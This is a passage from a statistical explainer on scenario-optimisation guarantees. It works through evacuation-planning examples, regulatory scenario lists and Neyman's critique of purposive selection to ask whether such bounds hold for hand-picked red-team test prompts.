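# What the scenario approach guarantees when red-team scenarios are hand-picked instead of randomly sampled

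## Calculating what a set of random scenarios guarantees

The scenario approach is a method from optimisation and control engineering for making a decision without knowing exactly what conditions it will meet. The user collects a finite number of cases, called scenarios, chooses the best decision that copes with all of them, and then calculates an upper limit on how often that decision will fail in new cases. The calculation requires the scenarios to be independent random draws from a single probability distribution, and the new cases to come from that same distribution.

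Many test sets do not meet this condition. Emergency planners often write their own scenarios, and so do red teams, which try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix it first. When the system is an AI model, a scenario may be a single adversarial prompt that someone wrote because it looked likely to work. Formulas exist for turning a result such as 0 failures in 300 prompts into a statement about how often the model will fail in use. To judge whether they apply to hand-picked scenarios, one needs to know what they guarantee when the scenarios are random and where their proofs use the randomness.

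### Sampling some conditions instead of guarding against all of them

Two older methods deal with the same kind of problem. In robust optimisation, the decision must work under every possible condition. In chance-constrained optimisation, which goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s, the goal is to find the best decision whose probability of failure stays below a chosen level. Both are hard to compute in general. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) gives two reasons why chance constraints are difficult. Checking even one candidate decision means computing a probability over many uncertain quantities at once, and the set of acceptable decisions usually has an irregular shape that makes it hard to search.

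Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, drew N conditions at random, ignored the rest, and solved the ordinary optimisation problem that remained. The solution may fail under some of the ignored conditions, so we need to know how large N must be to keep the share of conditions it fails under small.

In an invented example, the planners of a town below a dam must choose a clearance time T, the number of hours before a flood at which the order to evacuate goes out. The time the town takes to empty depends on conditions such as the hour, the weather, the number of people at home and the state of the roads. If δ is one complete set of conditions, R(δ) is the number of hours the town needs under it. The planners want T to be small because earlier orders cause more false alarms. They draw N sets of conditions at random, calculate R for each, and set T to the largest result,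 which is the smallest T that gives the town enough time to empty under every sampled set.

In this example the decision is T, and a scenario is one sampled δ. P is the probability distribution of the conditions that the town will actually meet. The violation probability V(T) is the probability, under P, that a new set of conditions needs more than T hours:

$$V(T) = P\{\delta : R(\delta) > T\}.$$

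The tolerance ε is the highest violation probability that the planners will accept, say 1%. Nobody can compute V(T) directly, because nobody knows P. Instead, the planners can use the theory to state that V(T) is at most ε, with probability β that this statement is false. β is the confidence parameter, and 1 − β is the confidence.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

V and β are probabilities of different failures. V is the probability that conditions in the next flood will require more time than the T the planners have fixed. β concerns the draw of the sample. The planners might have bad luck and draw N easy days, which would make T too short and put V above ε, and nothing in their data would show it.

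If a thousand towns faced the same P and each drew its own scenarios, their values of T would differ. With ε = 1% and β = 5%, we should expect no more than about fifty towns to get a T that fails more often than the 1% tolerance. A town can't tell from its own sample whether it is one of them. Computer scientists call this kind of statement "probably approximately correct", and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) uses that term for the scenario bounds, with β measuring the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

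Since β is usually easy to reduce, as the numbers below show, specialists tend to make it small enough to ignore. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolbox for the method, gives 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical values. Red-team statistics more often use the 5% familiar from other sciences. Both conventions appear below, so a reader comparing two guarantees should check which one each uses.

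### The proof for a single number

For the clearance time the whole proof fits in a paragraph. Let t be the time that exactly a fraction ε of all possible conditions exceed, so that the conditions needing longer than t are the slowest ε of P. The planners' T misses the tolerance only if T is smaller than t. But T is the largest of the N sampled times, so T is smaller than t only if every one of the N draws missed the slowest ε. A single draw misses it with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so all N miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Hence

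$$\text{probability that } V(T) > \varepsilon \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

and the guarantee holds at confidence 1 − β as soon as $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$. (The sign is ≤ and not = because several conditions may need exactly the same time, which can only help.)

The proof relies on two assumptions. Each draw misses the slow conditions with probability 1 − ε only if it comes from P, the distribution in which those conditions make up a fraction ε. The N probabilities can be multiplied together only if no draw affects another. Draws that meet both requirements are called i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed. The proof works for any shape of P and any number of uncertain quantities in δ.

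Solving for N gives N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 1% and β = 5% that is 298.07, so the planners need 299 scenarios. Solving for ε instead gives the tolerance that N scenarios support, $\varepsilon = 1-\beta^{1/N}$. With the same β, twelve random scenarios, a respectable number for a planning exercise, bound V only at about 22%.

| Random scenarios N | Bound on V at β = 5% | Bound on V at β = 10⁻⁶ | Bound on the average V |
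|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 68% | 7.7% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 21% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% | 1.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.33% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.46% | 0.03% |

Halving ε roughly doubles the number of scenarios needed. Reducing β, the chance of a false guarantee, from 5% to one in a million multiplies that number by only about 4.6, because it depends on the logarithm of β.

The last column gives the probability, before any scenarios are drawn, that a T made from N scenarios will fail on the next case. T fails only if the next case is the slowest of all N + 1, and by symmetry the chance of that is at most 1/(N + 1). For twelve scenarios this is 7.7%, which is lower than the 22% because it averages over lucky and unlucky samples. The 22% holds for all but the unluckiest 5% of samples, so it is the figure that should matter to a planner who will use one particular T for years.

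Calafiore and Campi proved the general form of the averaged result, which is that with d decision variables, the average violation probability is at most d/(N + 1). O'Sullivan and colleagues derive the same expression from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that ranks a new observation among earlier ones. They also note that some of their results need only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition than independence. Data are exchangeable if their probability does not depend on their order. Scenarios that somebody selected for their difficulty are not exchangeable with the next ordinary day, so the weaker condition does not extend the guarantee to them.

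### Several decisions at once

A real plan sets more than one number. Suppose ten roads lead out of the town and the planners must also decide what share of the traffic to send down each. Nine shares determine the tenth, so those nine and T make d = 10 decision variables. The planners look for the shares that give the smallest T, where every road must clear its share within T hours in every scenario.

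More freedom makes it easier to fit the plan to the sample. The optimiser can exploit peculiarities of the N days that the planners happened to draw, for instance by sending heavy traffic down a road that no sampled storm had blocked. So the same N ought to give a weaker guarantee, and it does. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β if

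$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\,(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\,\varepsilon^i \;\le\; \beta .$$

Here $\binom{N}{i}$ is the number of ways to pick i scenarios out of N. When d = 1, only the i = 0 term remains, and the formula simplifies to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$.

The sum is the probability that fewer than d out of N independent draws land in a region of probability ε. For the clearance time, a bad outcome required that no draw reached the slow conditions. With ten variables, the bound allows for a bad outcome even when up to nine draws reached the corresponding bad region.

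The number of variables, d, appears because it limits how many support scenarios there can be. These are the scenarios whose removal would change the solution. T normally has one, the slowest day in the sample, and deleting any other day leaves T unchanged. A convex problem with d variables never has more than d support scenarios, which follows from Helly's theorem, a classical result in geometry. In two dimensions, for example, the optimum can sit at a corner where two constraints meet and hold it in place, while all the other constraints are slack.

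Campi and Garatti turn this into the formula by first taking problems that always have exactly d support scenarios. Pick any d scenarios, solve the problem with those alone, and call α the violation probability of the result. These d scenarios are the support of the full sample exactly when the other N − d all happen to be cases that the solution already handles, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^{N-d}$. There are $\binom{N}{d}$ possible groups of d, all equally likely to be the support, and one of them must be. So $\binom{N}{d}$ times the average of $(1-\alpha)^{N-d}$ equals 1. This has to be true for every sample size N from d upwards, and only one distribution of α satisfies all those equations together: the probability that α is at most a must be $a^d$, whatever the problem. What remains is to add up the bad cases, in which some group is the support and its α exceeds ε:

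$$\binom{N}{d}\int_{\varepsilon}^{1} (1-\alpha)^{N-d}\; d\,\alpha^{d-1}\,\mathrm{d}\alpha \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

For these "fully supported" problems, the formula gives the exact probability, so it can't be improved without more information. Problems with fewer support scenarios do at least as well. The proof uses independence when it multiplies N − d factors of 1 − α, and it uses the common distribution when it treats all groups as equally likely. If an expert chose some of the scenarios because they were hard, those scenarios are more likely than the rest to be support scenarios, so the groups are no longer equally likely and the counting step fails.

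The theorem also requires the problem to be convex, which means that if two plans both work in a scenario, every mixture of them must work too. Traffic shares meet this condition, but a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to build a second bridge, does not. Geng and Xie point out that a non-convex problem can have more support scenarios than variables. Every sampled problem must also have a solution, with some room around it in the set of feasible plans. The solution should be unique, although a fixed rule for breaking ties will do. An analyst can usually check these conditions or work around them, but can't check the i.i.d. assumption by looking at the optimisation problem, because that assumption concerns how the data were generated.

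### How many scenarios for ten variables

For d = 10, ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the smallest N is 643 scenarios, which a computer finds by trial because the sum can't be solved for N algebraically. At β = 10⁻⁵ the smallest N is 581, so making β ten times smaller requires 62 more scenarios. Tightening ε requires many more. In Campi and Garatti's table for β = 10⁻⁵, lowering ε from 5% to 1% raises N from 581 to 2,942.

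Several explicit formulas can be evaluated on a pocket calculator, but they give more scenarios than necessary. Geng and Xie quote a popular one, $N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right)$. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) reduces the constant 2 to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, and replaces d with d − 1.

| Condition on N | N for d = 10, ε = 5%, β = 10⁻⁶ |
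|---|---|
| Exact binomial sum (Campi and Garatti) | 643 |
| (1.58/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1) (Alamo and colleagues) | 722 |
| (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) (quoted by Geng and Xie) | 953 |
| d/(εβ) − 1 (Calafiore and Campi) | 199,999,999 |

The last row is the original 2005 condition. Calafiore and Campi derived it by applying Markov's inequality to the average violation, a crude step that makes N grow with 1/β instead of its logarithm. The two hundred million is a result of this early proof technique, not the difficulty of the problem. The exact sum is now so easy to compute that there is little reason to use the other conditions except for a quick estimate.

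Campi and Garatti use a geometric example to show how much such refinements can matter. They draw 1,650 random points in a plane and fit the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains them all, a problem with three variables. The theorem gives a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵ that the strip contains at least 99% of the probability. An earlier formula, applied to the same points, gives a confidence of −47.4, which provides no information.

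### Counting the scenarios that mattered

The number of variables is often a poor measure of how closely a solution has fitted its sample. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) gives an example in which the decision must stay inside a sphere of random radius. Only the smallest sampled sphere matters, so there is one support scenario however many variables the decision has. The theorem still requires more scenarios as the number of variables grows. At ε = 5% and β = 10⁻³, it requires 923 scenarios for 30 variables and 2,230 for 100. Someone who knew in advance that there would be only one support scenario could use the single-variable formula, which requires 135.

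Usually one does not know this in advance, but one can look afterwards. The complexity of a solution is the number of scenarios that determine it, in the sense that the others could go without changing it. Campi and Garatti, in *Wait and judge*, proved that the observed complexity k can stand in for d at a modest surcharge: the conclusions come close to those for a problem that had k variables from the start. In the version that Wooding and colleagues use, the analyst solves the problem, counts k, and finds the number t between 0 and 1 that satisfies

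$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}t^{\,i-k} \;=\; \binom{N}{k}t^{\,N-k}.$$

The bound on the violation probability is then ε(k) = 1 − t. If all N scenarios matter, ε(N) is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Applied to the ten-road plan with its 643 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the equation gives these figures:

| Number of deciding scenarios | Bound on V if known before sampling | Bound on V if observed after solving |
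|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.9% |

Not knowing the number of support scenarios beforehand raises the bound by about 0.9 percentage points in each row. A planner who finds that only three of the 643 days shaped the plan can report 3.8%, where the standard theorem would give 5%. If all ten possible support scenarios are active, waiting for the count gives a slightly worse bound than the standard theorem. For a single clearance time, the count is always one, so the simple formula is better. With 299 scenarios and β = 5%, it gives 1%, while the observed-complexity equation gives about 2.3%.

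This count bears on future failures because k/N is the failure rate found by leaving out each scenario in turn, solving again, and testing the new solution on the omitted scenario. If that was a support scenario, the new solution fails on it. Otherwise the solution is unchanged and still copes. This argument needs the non-degeneracy condition, which rules out ties such as exact duplicates among the scenarios. *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) accordingly finds that confidence intervals for the violation probability centre on the complexity divided by N. For three deciding days out of 643, that centre is 0.47%. The 3.8% is much larger because β is one in a million.

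Later work extends the idea well beyond convex problems. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) places only three conditions on the rule for making the decision. The order of the scenarios must not matter, new scenarios that the current decision already handles must leave it unchanged, and any new scenario that it fails must change it. The clearance time meets these conditions, and plans with yes-or-no choices can too. The scenarios must still be i.i.d.

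*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) points out that these bounds can be computed only after the problem is solved, so a planner cannot use them to decide how many scenarios to collect. Computing them can also be slow when the problem is not convex. In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), which used electricity-demand data, the bound based on the solution's complexity took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average to compute, while a bound based on a proxy for that complexity took half a millisecond. At β = 10⁻⁶, all the bounds in that study were above the failure rate measured on the held-out half of the data.

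β limits the probability that the whole procedure gives a wrong bound on V, across all the values of k that might have come out. It doesn't follow that, once k has come out as 3, the probability that V exceeds 3.8% is at most β. The bound could fail more often than β among samples that yield k = 3, and less often among others. Garatti and Campi proved in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that nobody can make such conditional claims from the data alone, though a mild prior assumption about the distribution of the complexity is enough to recover them. The distinction rarely matters when β is one in a million, but it might when β is 5%.

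### Testing something that is already fixed

Often the plan or system already exists, and we only need to know how often it fails. This is simpler than optimising, because the plan or system does not depend on the scenarios, and the calculation does not require convexity or a count of variables. Each random scenario is an independent test that the plan or system fails with probability V.

Suppose N independent scenarios produce v failures. The upper bound on V is the largest value γ for which seeing v failures or fewer would still have probability at least β:

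$$\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{N}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{N-i} \;\ge\; \beta .$$

Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Geng and Xie's survey includes it as a way to check a candidate decision, whatever method produced it. With no failures, the sum has one term and the bound is $1-\beta^{1/N}$, which is the clearance-time formula. At β = 5%, the bound is close to 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 299 clean tests it gives 1.003%, compared with an exact figure of 0.997%. For twelve it gives 25%, compared with an exact figure of 22%, so the approximation is conservative when N is small.

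A single failure in 299 tests raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%, and a tester who wants to keep the bound at 1% despite that failure needs 473 tests in total. The formula assumes that the number of tests is fixed in advance, so it does not apply when someone keeps testing until the results look good.

Calafiore and Campi suggest checking a finished solution differently, by drawing a fresh batch of scenarios, taking the observed failure rate, and applying Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. Estimating V to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 scenarios. This is far more than 299 because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every failure rate, including rates near one half, where random variation is greatest. If failures are rare and only an upper limit matters, the binomial bound is clearly better.

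The scenarios in that suggestion need to be fresh because the planners built the ten-road plan to pass all 643 of the original ones. Treating those as 643 independent tests of a fixed plan would give a bound of 2.1% at β = 10⁻⁶, but the correct bound is 5%. The sum over d terms accounts for using the same scenarios both to shape the plan and to test it.

An intermediate case, in which the planners choose from a short list of finished plans, doesn't need convexity either. Alamo and colleagues show that it is enough to multiply the test's failure probability by the length of the list. At ε = 1% and β = 5%, one plan needs 299 clean scenarios, while the best of twenty needs 597, the smallest N for which $20 \times 0.99^N \le 0.05$. The number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing among many candidates is practical, provided that the planners drew up the list before they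 saw the scenarios.

### What the bound leaves out

From the 299 random days and the clearance time T they produced, the planners can state with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of future conditions need longer than T. This doesn't limit how much longer those conditions might need, because a ten-minute overrun and a three-day overrun each count as one failure in V. *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* addresses the degree of violation as well as its probability, and derives a separate upper bound on the degree.

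Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which the decision x should be as small as possible. For all but one in a million conditions, x = 0 is good enough, but in the remaining millionth, x would have to be a million. Robust optimisation therefore gives x = 1,000,000. The scenario approach will almost certainly never draw the rare condition, so it gives x = 0, with a violation probability of 10⁻⁶ and a shortfall of a million when the violation occurs. Calafiore and Campi present this as a possible advantage, since tolerating a tiny risk can greatly improve the result in all other conditions. That may well be true for a company's running costs, but for a dam it depends entirely on what happens in the rare condition.

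The bound also does not identify which cases fail. It limits the failure rate averaged over P, and failures may be concentrated in particular conditions. If winter nights with a closed bridge make up half a percent of all conditions, T could fail on every one of them and still meet a tolerance of 1%. The overall bound therefore gives little assurance to the residents who live across that bridge. A planner who wants the same bound for winter nights has to draw 299 scenarios from winter nights alone.

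Calafiore and Campi remark that the distribution P plays two roles: the scenarios are drawn from it, and V measures failure under it. They allow P to express how important the user considers different cases instead of how often they occur. This is legitimate, but V then becomes an importance-weighted share of failures and should not be read as a rate per flood or per thousand users. Drawing at random from a list that experts wrote has a similar effect, because the bound then applies to the list.

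The scenarios come from a sampling distribution, Q, and the plan or system will be used under a deployment distribution, P. The two can differ, but every formula above assumes Q = P. Wooding and colleagues, like many others in the field, call their bound distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the distribution is, so nobody has to know or model it. The scenarios must still come from the same distribution that the bound is meant to cover. If the planners drew their 299 days from summer records, T has a 1% guarantee for summer, but it could fail every time on winter nights without contradicting the theorem.

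## Checking whether the scenarios were drawn at random

Because they draw at random, planners who sample only summer days still get a guarantee, though it applies to the wrong season. Planners who write their own scenarios don't draw at random at all. To see what they lose, we can go back to the proof for the clearance time and mark the steps that depend on the random draw.

### The two steps that need a random draw

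In the proof, the chance that all N scenarios miss the slowest ε of conditions is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The base is 1 − ε because each scenario is drawn from the same distribution as future conditions. If the scenarios instead come from a distribution Q that gives the slow conditions probability q, the chance becomes $(1-q)^N$. Suppose the slow conditions make up 1% of future emergencies but only 0.1% of the town's records, perhaps because nobody took notes on the worst nights. Then 299 independent draws from the records have a 74% chance of missing the slow conditions entirely, instead of the 5% the planners expected.

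The exponent N is correct only if the scenarios are drawn independently. Suppose the planners draw one day at random and make another 298 scenarios by changing its details slightly. If the variants are slow exactly when the original day is slow, all 299 miss the slow days with probability 99%. A less extreme version is common in practice. Twelve random days with 25 variants of each make 300 scenarios, but if the variants behave like their originals, the set supports only the bound for twelve draws, which is 22% instead of 1%.

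The formula (1 − ε)^N doesn't apply to a list written by planners, because neither its base nor its exponent is justified. Each scenario on a finished list either belongs to the slowest ε or does not, so its chance of missing them is 0 or 1. The chance that the whole list misses them is also 0 or 1, and the planners don't know which. β was the share of a thousand towns, each drawing its own sample, that would end up with a false guarantee. With a written list, there is no other sample the planners might have drawn, so β has no meaning and N doesn't provide a bound.

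Treating the planners as the random element, on the grounds that a different team might have written a different list, does not by itself make β valid. Q would then be the distribution of conditions that planners think of, and the formula would still require Q to equal P. Conditions that no planner thinks of would have probability zero under Q, however often they occur in reality. The formula would also treat the scenarios as independent, even though one team wrote them all in the same week. A planner may still have a personal degree of belief that the list is good enough, and may be right, but must base that belief on knowledge of the town rather than on the formula.

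### A list that omits a blocked stairway

In another invented example, the planners of an office tower with two stairways write twelve scenarios. They vary the hour, the number of people in the building, the floor where the fire starts and the number of people who need help on the stairs. Their plan sends half the occupants down each stairway, and in all twelve scenarios everybody gets out in time. None of the scenarios includes a blocked stairway. But smoke or a locked door blocks one of the stairways in 8% of real emergencies, and the plan fails in all of these, so V is at least 8%.

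The planners could write a thousand variations of each scenario. If both stairways are open in every variation, the plan passes 12,000 tests, but V is still at least 8%. Treating the tests as 12,000 random draws would give a bound of 0.025%, which is about 320 times too low.

| Number of scenarios | Bound on V if drawn at random (β = 5%) | Chance that random draws all miss the blocked stairway | V if a written list omits it |
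|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 37% | at least 8% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 5.0% | at least 8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.02% | at least 8% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | practically zero | at least 8% |

Random draws can also miss the stairway, and a set of twelve does so more than a third of the time. But the chance of a miss, shown in the third column, shrinks at a known rate as the number of draws grows, which is why the planners can rely on the second column. Adding scenarios to a hand-picked list doesn't reduce the chance of a miss at any known rate.

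A short list of scenarios can still be a good one. For the clearance time, a single scenario is enough if it is the slowest condition that can ever occur, because T then covers every condition and V is 0. The planners could argue that the town takes longest to empty when it is full, on a winter night, with the bridge closed, and that nothing else could slow it further. If they are right, that one scenario gives a stronger guarantee than any random sample could. The guarantee depends entirely on their argument, so adding eleven easier scenarios would not strengthen it.

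A good reason to write scenarios by hand is to find failures. Someone who knows about the locked door can test it in the first scenario, while random sampling needs 36 draws for a 95% chance of including it. A hazard that occurs once in a thousand emergencies needs 2,995 draws for the same chance. A failure on a scenario that could really happen proves that the plan can fail, however the scenario was chosen. The selection method matters when the plan passes and the planners want to draw conclusions about cases they did not test.

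### How researchers construct evacuation scenarios

Researchers who optimise evacuation plans seldom have a distribution to sample. In *A Robust Chance Constraint Programming Approach for Evacuation Planning*, Lim, Rungta and Davishan (2018) note that large evacuations are rare, that data on them are limited, and that estimates of how many people will leave usually rely on expert judgement. In their example, Hurricane Rita, the estimate for the Greater Houston area was 686,000 evacuees, but the actual number was 1,800,000.

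One response is to write a few scenarios and give each a probability. *Minimization of mean-CVaR evacuation time of a crowd using rescue guides* (von Schantz, Ehtamo and Hostikka, 2020) simulates 200 passengers in a fictional terminal. The passengers have either just arrived or are about to depart, and they walk either slowly or fast, which makes four scenarios, with assigned probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. A search algorithm places up to four guides to reduce both the mean evacuation time and the conditional value-at-risk, which is the mean over the slowest 5% of outcomes. The slowest scenario has a probability of 0.2, so it accounts for all of the slowest 5%, and reducing the conditional value-at-risk amounts to improving the worst of the four scenarios.

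With four guides, the search found a plan that gives the shortest time in all four scenarios. The result applies only to those four scenarios, and von Schantz and his co-authors call their case a toy example. They suggest that real probabilities could come from passenger data or security cameras. Even then, the probabilities would weight the scenarios in an average by how often each occurs, while the bound on V requires the probability that the researchers would include each scenario.

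The same simulations show a problem with arguing from a single worst case. A lone guide, placed to speed up the slowest scenario, made another scenario slower. Passengers in that scenario walked faster than the guide and had already jammed the central intersection when the guide arrived and sent them all towards the same exit. The hardest scenario can therefore depend on the plan, so planners who choose it before settling the plan may choose the wrong one.

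Another response is to do without probabilities. In *A Two-Stage Robustness Approach to Evacuation Planning with Buses*, Goerigk, Deghdak and T'Kindt (2013) start from expert estimates of travel times, numbers of evacuees and available buses, and put an interval around each. The permitted combinations form an uncertainty set. They look for a bus timetable that drivers can adapt to any combination in the set with few changes, while keeping the worst evacuation time below a limit. A solution to the full problem covers every case in the set, however rare, but none outside it.

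The edge of the set therefore matters a great deal, and Goerigk and his co-authors cut some of it. They estimate the length of each evacuation by multiplying the number of busloads by the average trip time and dividing by the number of buses. They drop any combination whose estimate exceeds a chosen bound, because including extreme cases would make the plan too conservative. That is reasonable for someone who needs a usable timetable, but it means that some cases are missing because the evacuation would take very long.

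In studies of this type, we can learn little about the guarantee from the number of scenarios. *Robust evacuation planning with multiple objectives* (Nijhoff, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that replicates an earlier bus model, uses an uncertainty set in which the number of evacuees differs from the expected number at no more than Γ locations. The modeller chooses Γ, which is called the degree of pessimism. Nijhoff proves that keeping only the scenarios in which exactly Γ locations have their maximum number gives an equivalent model. With ten locations, five possible numbers at each and Γ = 3, this reduces the set from 8,441 scenarios to 120 without changing the guarantee.

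Lim and colleagues make a statement about probability without relying on scenarios. Their plan has to satisfy a distributionally robust chance constraint, which must hold under every distribution that agrees with a few known facts, such as the mean and variance of the number of evacuees, its range, or its symmetry. In the simplest case, by Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ exceeds $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ with probability at most ε, whatever its distribution. For ε = 5%, that is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.64 if the planner could assume a normal distribution.

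The extra margin protects against not knowing the shape of the distribution, but the planner must still get μ and σ right. If a planner had used the Rita estimate of 686,000 as the mean, this rule would have covered the actual figure of 1,800,000 only if the standard deviation was set to about 256,000 or more, which is 37% of the mean. The outcome still depends on expert judgement, but that judgement is now expressed as two numbers that others can examine.

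### Scenarios that regulators prescribe

Official guidance often fixes the scenarios in advance. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, does this for passenger ships. Its Maritime Safety Committee's *Revised Guidelines on Evacuation Analysis for New and Existing Passenger Ships* (2016) call for at least four cases. Two are ordinary evacuations, one at night and one by day. The other two repeat these with an added difficulty in the part of the ship that takes longest to assemble. Either the largest-capacity stairway there is out of use, or half the people from a neighbouring zone crowd in. The first option is preferred for ro-ro ferries, which carry vehicles. On other ships an analyst can apparently choose the second, and then no required scenario has a stairway out of use.

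All four cases leave out smoke, heat, the ship's motion and tilt, and families who stay together. To make up for such simplifications, the guidelines multiply the time for passengers to react and reach their assembly stations by 1.25. The result plus two thirds of the time for boarding and launching the lifeboats must not exceed 60 minutes, or 80 on some larger ships. The 25% margin allows for how much omitted factors might slow people down. It doesn't show how often the ship would exceed the limit, and the committee doesn't suggest that it does. The stated aim is to compare ships on benchmark scenarios "rather than simulating an actual emergency".

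The data inside a fixed scenario can have the same weakness as the choice of scenario. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on SAFEGUARD, an EU research project on ship evacuation, the passenger response times used in an earlier version of the guidelines came from a single vessel and could not represent passenger ships in general.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for Development of Evacuation Time Estimate Studies* (2021) recommends ten scenarios for nuclear plants and accepts as few as six. They vary the season, the day of the week, the time of day and the weather. One closes a segment of a major road, and another adds a special event with many visitors. The scenarios are meant to cover a "reasonable range of potential evacuation situations", and the guidance gives no probabilities for selecting them. A plant operator who leaves out a recommended scenario should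 state the reason.

Two seasons, weekday or weekend, day or evening, good or bad weather, and an open or closed road make 32 combinations. The nine scenarios other than the special event cover eleven of them. Bad weather appears only on weekdays in the daytime, and the road closes only on a summer weekday in good weather. An analyst who treated the longest of the ten evacuation times as close to the maximum could therefore miss a snowy night with a closed road. The NRC has a separate provision for major road disruptions, and it warns against combining worst-case assumptions because overestimating evacuation time can also lead to a bad decision.

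The NRC's approach seems sound for its purpose, which is to help officials choose between evacuating people and telling them to stay indoors. On a snowy winter weekday, officials can look up the estimated evacuation time for a winter weekday in bad weather without knowing how common such days are. But counting the ten scenarios as ten random trials would be a mistake.

### Neyman's objection to purposive selection

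Statisticians used the term purposive selection for hand-picking units that together resemble the whole population. The International Statistical Institute accepted this method alongside random sampling in 1925, as Brewer recounts in a history of the field. Neyman argued in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) that the two methods were not equivalent.

His main example was the work of the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani, who had to keep a sample of the 1921 census before the government destroyed the original sheets. They divided the country into 214 districts and chose 29 whose averages on seven characteristics agreed with the national averages. They thought random selection was hopeless because they calculated that 29 random districts had only about an 8% chance of coming as close as they wanted to the national mean income. A planner who can run only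 twelve scenarios may well reason the same way.

The 29 districts matched the country on the averages of the seven characteristics that Gini and Galvani had chosen. The averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly, and the spread of values around the averages agreed even less, including for the chosen seven. A scenario list may likewise have the right proportions of nights, winters and full buildings but the wrong proportion of blocked stairways, because nobody balanced it on stairways.

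Neyman then examined the method's assumption that the quantity of interest has a straight-line relation to the characteristic used for matching. He plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relation was far from straight. He also built four small populations of nine districts each, the first with an exactly straight relation and the others with increasingly curved ones. One sample of four districts, perfectly balanced on the matching characteristic, gave an error of 0 in the first population and errors of 0.71, 1.43 and 2.14 in the other three. An investigator with only the sample would have had no reliable way to tell which population it came from, because checking the relation requires the kind of large enquiry that the sample was meant to replace.

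Neyman's paper also introduced the term "confidence interval", and used the idea to define a representative method as one that lets the investigator state limits that are wrong no more often than a chosen rate, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Scenario theory sets the same standard, since its bounds are distribution-free and fail with probability at most β. Random sampling meets this standard, but Neyman thought that purposive selection does not. He accepted that it "may give sometimes perfect results", but attributed these to the investigator's intuition and luck.

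Neyman considered one way to apply probability theory to purposive selection. If several districts are equally suitable, the investigator might be choosing among them at random, which would make the sample random within narrow groups. But when the districts are large and few, most groups contain one district or none, so there is no random choice to make. The same problem arises when a planner makes up "a typical winter night" instead of having a computer pick one at random from a thousand recorded winter nights, because there is no group to choose from.

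The advice that followed was to divide the population into groups and sample at random within each, using many small units instead of a few large ones. Neyman allowed exceptions, such as choosing cases across a wide range of one quantity to learn how another changes with it. An engineer who wants to know how evacuation time grows with the number of people in the building should therefore choose the numbers deliberately, but that study would not measure how often the plan fails.

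### How small a selection effect can hide every failure

Neyman showed that purposive selection gives no control over the error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for its size. Imagine a complete list of M equally likely conditions, from which someone chooses a fraction f. For each condition let Y be 1 if it defeats the plan and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if it was chosen and 0 if not. The average of Y over the whole list is V. Then

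$$\text{observed failure rate} - V \;=\; \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma ,$$

where ρ is the correlation between R and Y over the whole list, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

The formula follows from the observed failure rate, which is the average of R × Y over all M conditions, divided by f. Subtracting V leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because R is 1 for a fraction f of the list and 0 for the rest. Dividing by f gives the formula. No step depends on how the conditions were chosen, so the formula holds for both random and hand-picked samples.

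Suppose 500 of 10,000 conditions defeat a plan, so V is 5%, and the planners choose 300. Then f is 0.03, the square root is 5.69 and σ is 0.218. For the planners to observe no failures at all, the error must be −0.05, and

$$\rho = \frac{-0.05}{5.69 \times 0.218} \approx -0.040 .$$

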